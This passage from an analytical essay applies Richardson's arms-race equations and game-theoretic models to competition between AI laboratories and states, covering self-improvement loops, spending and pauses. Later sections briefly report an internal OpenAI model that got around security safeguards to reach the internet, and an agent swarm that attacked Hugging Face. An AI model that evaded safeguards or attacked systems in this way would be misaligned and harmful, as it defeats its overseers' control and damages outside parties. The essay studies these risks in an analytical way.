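These are Richardson's equations, with fatigue as the speed of adjustment, except that the reaction lines are curved. The defender's best level always rises with the attacker's. The attacker's best level can rise with the defender's at first, because there is more defence to undermine, and then fall as attacks stop being worthwhile.

Bono proves that the race settles from any starting point if each side's best level of investment has an upper limit and there is only one equilibrium. The second condition is harder to establish. Bono's argument for it assumes that the attacker takes the defender's reply into account, but at the equilibrium in question each side takes the other's investment as given, so the argument does not show that the equilibrium is unique. Bono also excludes cases in which attacks undermine defences very quickly, because these can have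 several equilibria.

The paper's central measure is an arms race ratio, R, which is the increase in the chance of a breach from one more unit of attack divided by the decrease from one more unit of defence. R depends on the number of entry points, such as email and cloud accounts. If the defender has a fixed capacity to process warning signs, more entry points leave less capacity for each, unless what the defender learns at one also helps at the others. The table gives R before either side has invested, for a hypothetical case in which R would be 0.5 with a single entry point.

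| Share of information that carries over | R with 10 entry points | R with 100 entry points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50 |
| 10 per cent | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 50 per cent | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Bono concludes that sharing information between entry points and between organisations can matter more than buying more capability. The table supports this for the first unit each side buys. But each side keeps investing until the next unit is worth no more than it costs. If both pay the same for a unit and the attacker gains as much from a breach as the defender loses, R is 1 at any equilibrium where both invest, however well the defender shares information. Better sharing could still lead to fewer breaches without changing R at equilibrium.

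Bono does not estimate any of the quantities in R from data. R measures whose next unit has more effect, while Richardson's αβ > kl is the condition for a race to settle. A race that strongly favours the attacker can therefore still settle.

### A disaster that both sides fear

In Richardson's equations, one side's arms threaten only the other side, but an AI system that escapes control could also harm its developer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this risk in a game where two states each choose whether to pause or to race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost all economically relevant work.

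In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses regardless of what the other does. If they think it would be much less bad than losing the race, both race. Between these extremes, each may prefer to do whatever the other does. The leading state may also pause while the one behind races to catch up.

The case in which each state copies the other resembles the S-shaped responses that gave two stable levels of arms. But the states choose only once, so the model cannot show a race building up. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, so it reflects those researchers' judgement and does not measure how much risk racing adds. They also use opinion polls and expert statements as evidence that states will come to see a catastrophe as worse, though governments may not share the views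 of the public or the experts.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 and 1, which the firm can change at any moment. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed s. If the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits forever. A firm with capability A and a rival at B earns e^(uA − vB), so its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

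Suppose u is 0.2, v is 0.1, s is 0.5 and the discount rate is 30 per cent a year. (These rates are a tenth of those in one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, which makes them easier to read as yearly figures.) If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10 per cent a year. If both keep to the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow by about 5 per cent a year and there is no risk. Both firms do better by pacing if the yearly risk above the threshold is more than 5 per cent, assuming the risk is the same however far above the threshold they go.

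A firm that expects its rival to race regardless needs a stronger reason to slow down. If the leader briefly slows to the speed of the safety threshold, it avoids the risk during that time but permanently gives up some capability. Each year of slowing down gives up capability worth 10 per cent of profits, so the leader slows only if the risk is above 10 per cent a year. The firm behind always races, because only the leader's capability determines the risk.

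When racing carries a 5 to 10 per cent risk of disaster a year, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At 8 per cent, for example, pacing is worth 4 years of current profits to each firm and racing about 3.6, but neither firm can bring about the better outcome alone. Below 5 per cent, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, so a smaller risk can lead to more disasters. Two firms that race at a risk of 4 per cent a year have a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years, while two that pace when racing would carry a 6 per cent risk have none.

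These figures count only the firms' own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered the harm to everyone else. They think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China, but they do not fit the model to firms or states.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

In Richardson's model, governments see each other's arms, though sometimes late. An AI firm can use a powerful system internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag of L years between developing a system and deploying it. In their model, the rival sees only deployed systems, and only these earn profits or create risk.

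Suppose two firms are pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival notices after L years and races too. By then the first firm has a lead of L(1 − s), and it keeps that lead because both now move at full speed. With s at 0.5, a one-year lag gives it a lead worth six months of full-speed development. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more tempting. In the example, the longest lag at which pacing can survive depends on the risk:

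| Yearly risk above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | None |
| 6 per cent | 0.9 years |
| 7 per cent | 2.0 years |
| 8 per cent | 3.5 years |
| 9 per cent | 6.1 years |
| 10 per cent or more | Any |

With these numbers, a six-month lag prevents pacing only if the risk is between 5 and about 5.6 per cent. But if profits, risks and discounting all ran ten times as fast, every lag in the table would be a tenth as long, and six months would be too long for pacing in every row except the last two. The direction of the effect follows firmly from the model, but its size depends on rates that nobody has measured.

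Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator track it. They make the strong assumption that a system creates no risk until it is released. If undeployed systems were also dangerous, a firm that raced in secret would face the risk sooner, which would make cheating less attractive. The public could then also be at risk without knowing it.

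In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, what developers learn from each other drives the growth, so more openness could have the opposite effect. Both results can hold if an evaluator reports how capable a system is without revealing how the developer built it.

### Racing without reacting

Strong reactions cause runaway races in Richardson's equations, but they can help to prevent one in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Firms in that model can keep pacing because each knows that if it races, its rival will too. This threat works only on a firm that looks ahead, and Richardson deliberately assumed that people did not. A firm that matched its rival's last move would start a race after a single false report of racing.

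Richardson's equations show more simply how two sides can push each other into a race that neither wants, because the test for stability needs only four coefficients. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm has to know the size of the risk, the speed of safety progress and how capability affects profits, and then work out what its rival will do.

When both of their firms race, however, neither reacts to the other. Each moves at full speed whatever its rival does, so in Richardson's notation the defence coefficients are zero and only the grievances drive the build-up. Two laboratories that both appear to be racing could therefore fit either model. If one of them slowed down for a reason of its own, such as a technical failure, the other would ease off too under Richardson's equations, whereas a firm committed to racing would carry on at full speed.

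## What does the mathematics say, and not say, about escalation between AI rivals?

Richardson's equations show how AI rivals could push each other into a runaway race, and how progress could run away without rivalry if AI systems speed up their own development. But nobody has estimated the coefficients for any pair of laboratories or states, so we can't use the equations to determine which of these is happening. The equations also have no term for a decisive lead, an accident or a decision to attack.

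### What the terms would mean

| Term | Two laboratories | Two states | How well we can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms, x and y | Computing power, spending or capability | National computing power, public spending or military use of AI | Spending fairly well, computing power roughly, capability only through tests |
| Reaction, k and l | Chips and staff a laboratory adds because its rival has more | Subsidies and military projects that answer the other state's progress | Only by watching how one side responds when the other changes |
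| Fatigue, α and β | Cost, shortages of chips and electricity, harder research problems | Budget limits, public opposition, the other side's export controls | In part, through prices and budgets |
| Grievance, g and h | Customer demand, ambition, belief in the benefits of AI | Distrust, prestige, hopes of economic growth | Hardly at all |

The same motive can belong in different rows. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Only Anthropic's behaviour could show whether this motive is part of g or k. It is part of g if Anthropic would build at the same pace whatever China did, and part of k if Anthropic would slow down when China slowed.

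Whether a race runs away can also depend on what x measures. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* quotes Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, as saying that expanding capability takes exponentially growing amounts of money. Suppose each doubling of spending adds one point of capability, and spending doubles every year. Spending then runs away, but capability rises by only one point a year.

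If x is computing power, part of α is the rate at which chips break down or become obsolete. A laboratory that loses a fifth of its chips this way each year has an α of at least 0.2, even if it has unlimited money. It must keep buying chips to hold x constant, so high spending doesn't always mean that x is rising.

Rivals care most about capability, which is also the hardest thing to measure. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI calls this its closest approximation of a model's IQ and will publish its own progress. But UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparison difficult.

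Estimating kl, the product of the two defence coefficients, does not require a common scale, only that each laboratory measure itself consistently over time. Doubling one laboratory's scale doubles one coefficient and halves the other, so kl stays the same. A common scale is still needed to say who is ahead.

### When AI speeds up its own development

Richardson assumed that fatigue was positive, which is reasonable for battleships, since a fleet costs money and doesn't build the next fleet. An AI system can help to build its successor. Suppose each unit of capability adds m units a year to further progress, while cost and the difficulty of research take away d units. Then

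dx/dt = ky + mx − dx + g

and the fatigue coefficient α is d − m. If m is greater than d, α is negative, and a laboratory's own progress pushes it forward faster than cost and difficulty hold it back. With no rival (k = 0), the equation becomes dx/dt = (m − d)x + g, which is exponential growth.

Stability also requires α + β to be positive, as it does with curved responses. If both sides have negative fatigue, this sum is negative, so the race is unstable even when αβ is greater than kl.

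The table shows two matched laboratories with d = 0.4 per year. The doubling times are the ones they eventually approach.

| Self-improvement, m | Fatigue, α | With rivalry, k = 0.1 | Without rivalry, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Settles | Settles |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | Doubles every 14 years | Settles |
| 0.7 | −0.3 | Doubles every 1.7 years | Doubles every 2.3 years |

In the middle row, the build-up runs away only because rivalry and self-improvement act together, so a government could stop the race by dealing with either one. In the bottom row, ending the rivalry would only slow the growth. More rivals make the middle case more common. With four such laboratories, each reacting to the other three, even the build-up in the top row would run away.

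In principle, the gap between laboratories could help distinguish these cases. In an ordinary Richardson race, the gap between matched rivals always settles, but in the bottom row k + α is negative, so the gap grows at 0.2 per year. This test works only if the two laboratories are alike, since unequal coefficients can also make a gap widen.

Amodei has proposed to slow this loop directly. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei also wants a law that would start with a wait of about 60 to 90 days, UA.News reports. He compares the mechanism to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

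We can treat the wait as a delay of τ years in the self-improvement term. For a laboratory with no rival, the growth rate λ then satisfies

λ + d = m·e^(−λτ)

If m is greater than d, this equation has a positive solution however large τ is, so a fixed wait can't stop a runaway. But the wait slows a fast runaway much more than a slow one. In the table, d is 0.4 in both rows, and m is 0.7 in the first row and 3.4 in the second.

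| Doubling time with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 years | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 12 weeks | 13.5 weeks | 20 weeks |

A 14-day wait therefore makes almost no difference if progress is slow. If progress is very fast, it makes only a modest difference, but the longer wait would matter a good deal.

### Whether such a loop exists in 2026

Much of the evidence for a loop comes from the companies that would be in it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic says that its model Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges into its systems, and that its engineers ship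 about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago.

By September, Amodei (2026) was making the stronger claim, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

Code is a poor measure of m, though, because m depends on how much extra capability the work produces, and eight times as much code need not bring eight times as many discoveries. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index of the most capable models had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That growth is fast but not obviously accelerating. The data ended on 1 September, too early to show much of a change that began in the summer, and a steady rise on an index may hide exponential growth in what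 it measures.

Faster progress could also come from bigger budgets. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to know how quickly a laboratory would improve if its computing power and staff stayed constant.

Anthropic wrote in June that it had not reached full self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor on its own. The equations require only that m exceed d, which could happen while people still do much of the work. AI could also speed up research a great deal without m exceeding d, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The 2026 evidence makes it likely that m is above zero, but it doesn't show that α is negative.

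### Why spending rose

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent from about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Much of the money goes on data centres for AI, so the rise looks like an arms race.

The totals could also have risen like this if the companies were not reacting to one another. Customers may have ordered more AI services from all four, or all four may have become more optimistic about what AI will earn. Richardson had five annual totals, but two totals give only a single rise, which any of these explanations fits perfectly.

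Suppose four equal companies react only to one another, with no fatigue and no grievance. Their spending rises by 77 per cent in a year if each has a defence coefficient of 0.19 toward each of the others. If fatigue is 0.2, the same growth requires a coefficient of 0.26. If spending instead grows by 77 per cent only because each company is keeping up with demand from its own customers, the coefficient is zero.

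The most useful evidence would be an event that directly affects only one company's spending. More years of totals wouldn't help much. Suppose a local authority refuses to supply electricity to one company's new data centres, and the company spends $20 billion less than it had planned. If rivals react to each other's spending with a coefficient of 0.19, each should spend nearly $4 billion less a year later than it otherwise would have. If customer demand drives spending, the rivals should keep to their plans, or even spend more as they take on customers the company can't serve. If optimism drives it, they should keep to their plans unless the refusal makes them expect trouble of their own.

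Other data would help test these explanations. Order books would show whether demand rose before spending did. Quarterly plans would show whether one company's increase regularly follows another's, although a company that expects its rival to expand may move first. Minutes of board meetings would be even more useful, but companies don't publish them.

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent computing power to AI laboratories, so they see a race between laboratories as customer demand. The defence coefficients between these three companies could be zero even while their customers were racing. An analyst should therefore identify which organisations are racing before estimating any coefficients.

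### A reaction also transmits cuts

The term ky works in both directions, so a laboratory with a positive k also builds more slowly when its rival holds less. People who argue that one laboratory can't slow down alone, because its rivals would carry on, assume that the rivals' k is close to zero when that laboratory cuts back.

Without grievances, the two matched laboratories with α = −0.3 and k = 0.1 both grow at 0.4 per year. Suppose one stops for six weeks and then resumes under the same equation. In the long run, half the delay passes to its rival, so both end up three weeks behind where they would have been. If k is zero, the laboratory that stopped stays six weeks behind and its rival is not delayed.

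The delay spreads slowly to the rival when k is small. One year after the pause, the first laboratory is still about 5.5 weeks behind its old path and the rival only half a week. With k at 0.5, they are about 4.1 and 1.9 weeks behind. With more rivals, each laboratory's eventual delay is smaller. If there are four matched laboratories, a six-week pause by one eventually delays each of them by a week and a half.

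A temporary pause leaves the coefficients unchanged, so it postpones a runaway race without ending it. In a race that settles, if one side permanently lowers its grievance, both sides settle at lower levels, even if the rival promises nothing.

All this assumes, as Richardson did, that a side responds equally strongly to its rival's increases and cuts. A laboratory might hurry when its rival moves ahead but treat a pause as a chance to catch up. Pauses would then spread little or not at all, even though increases would. Nobody has measured whether AI laboratories behave this way.

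### Pledges and pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This policy is close to a written statement of a positive k, because it makes Anthropic's restraint depend on its rivals' progress. But it isn't a measurement of k, because it describes what the company would do in a situation that might not arise.

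Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops large models, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

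These fast reactions were to a pledge, not to a change in x, since a laboratory can admit evaluators and go on building at the same speed. The laboratories also had a common reason to respond. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Amodei urged every leading company to act as if this had happened to it. Altman said OpenAI had already been discussing the pace of development for weeks.

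OpenAI's pause later that month is a better test because it began with a problem at OpenAI itself. Lotz reports that one of the company's internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models. If Anthropic had a large positive k, it should then have slowed too. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January.

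The order of events fits a reaction, but it fits other explanations too.

| Why Anthropic might have delayed | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause reduced the pressure to hurry | Anthropic resumes sooner if OpenAI speeds up |
| Both companies became more worried about safety | Anthropic keeps waiting whatever OpenAI does |
| Each new model costs more than the last | Anthropic also cuts its orders for chips |
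| Anthropic had enough of a lead to spare the time | Anthropic resumes when a rival comes close |

Amodei's account supports the second row. He said the delay was proactive and not prompted by a security incident. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to alignment, security and monitoring, according to UA.News, and it may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with progress on safety by January. However, smaller research projects continue and will make up part of the lost time.

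Albergotti's view is closer to the third row. He thinks a slowdown suits the laboratories, because investors can see a path to profit more easily if the companies aren't spending billions on an endless race. In Richardson's terms, the burden of that spending is fatigue. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower race. The timing is compatible with sincere concern, but we would also expect it from the February policy, which permits a pause when the company has a lead.

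On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but OpenAI didn't announce a matching delay. OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". It wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind, as Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports. OpenAI evidently doesn't expect its rivals to slow down in proportion when it does.

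The laboratories may not be free to agree to a joint slowdown, because competition authorities could treat it as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal. Even without an agreement, independent evaluators could record how each laboratory's work changed after another one paused, which is the evidence needed to estimate k.

Amodei also describes a reaction that he wants to strengthen. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If x is safety effort instead of capability, a high k is an advantage, because each improvement by one laboratory leads the others to improve too. Amodei is an interested party, though he admits that being ahead lets a company do more to improve others' practices but also accelerates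 the field. Whether its lead makes the industry safer depends on which effect is stronger, and he gives no figures for either.

### The two governments

Neither government welcomed the September call to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. In Richardson's equations, two governments that each want to be ahead of the other can push each other into a runaway race.

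Within two weeks, the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks' aims included preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models and opening a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this.

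None of these measures limits x or y. Better information might lower k if each side has been overestimating the other, and talks might lower g and h. The warning channel addresses accidents, which the equations omit. So the dialogue could make war less likely without slowing the race, and a continued build-up wouldn't prove that the dialogue had failed.

American export controls on advanced chips affect the race more directly. They make computing power more expensive for China, which raises β, but they may also raise China's grievance, h. In the earlier stable example, with the United States as the first side, raising β from 0.5 to 0.7 makes the two sides settle at about 32 and 19 instead of 40 and 30. If the controls also raise h from 7 to 13, the sides settle at 40 and 30 again, though China now pays more for each unit and resents its rival more. These numbers are invented, but they show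 that predicting the controls' effect on the race requires estimating their effect on grievance as well as on cost.

### What the equations leave out

Smith, citing the historian Joseph Maiolo, notes that arms races, unlike athletic races, have no finish line. Richardson's equations therefore suit the battleship race better than the race many people imagine for AI, in which the first to build superintelligence wins something permanent. A finish line would change how rivals behave near the end. Fudenberg and Koh mention some economic models of research races in which competitors who are behind become discouraged and fall away. In Richardson's original equations, a side that is behind keeps responding in the same proportion.

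A decisive lead is also hard to get in Richardson's equations. Suppose two laboratories stand at 11 and 10 units and each grows at 0.3 per year through self-improvement alone. After three years they have about 27 and 25 units, and the leader is still just under four months ahead, as it always will be. A decisive lead requires growth that rises more than proportionally with a laboratory's level. If each laboratory's level x instead follows dx/dt = 0.03x², which gives nearly the same growth at first, the leader has 1,100 units after three years and the other laboratory has 100.

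This difference is central to Katzke and Futerman's argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They point out that if superintelligence improved military power only gradually, other states could build their own and keep up. It would give a decisive military advantage only if the improvement were extremely rapid and also undermined nuclear deterrence. But a state is most likely to lose control of the system under those same conditions, and a rival has most reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished.

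Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival would hold back only if it didn't understand what was at stake, couldn't see the project or thought it could win the race itself. They conclude that informed states face a trust dilemma rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumptions of those who want the United States to race, including that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Their argument is therefore not evidence for that assumption, and it is much weaker if progress is gradual.

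Richardson's equations can't represent an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. In them, a side that fears its rival builds more arms but never tries to destroy the rival's. The equations would also get the timing wrong, because each side responds most strongly when the rival's arms are largest, whereas a state that feared a decisive advantage would have most reason to act before the rival had it.

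Richardson's equations also leave out accidents. A level of x that is harmless to its owner in the equations might be dangerous to everyone. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In Richardson's terms, a pause brings dx/dt to zero but doesn't lower x, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, systems that are already too advanced for existing safeguards keep creating risk during a pause.

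The equations cannot forecast even the build-up until somebody estimates the coefficients, and small errors in those estimates can change the forecast from growth to decline. Suppose two matched laboratories have no grievances, and a researcher estimates k at 0.5 and α at 0.45, each give or take 0.1. The growth rate, k − α, could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.25. After five years, their combined capability could have fallen by about half or grown to about three and a half times its starting level.

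Collecting data for longer may not narrow that range as it normally would. If AI systems take over more of the research each year, α falls each year, and a five-year average will be higher than the laboratory's current α.
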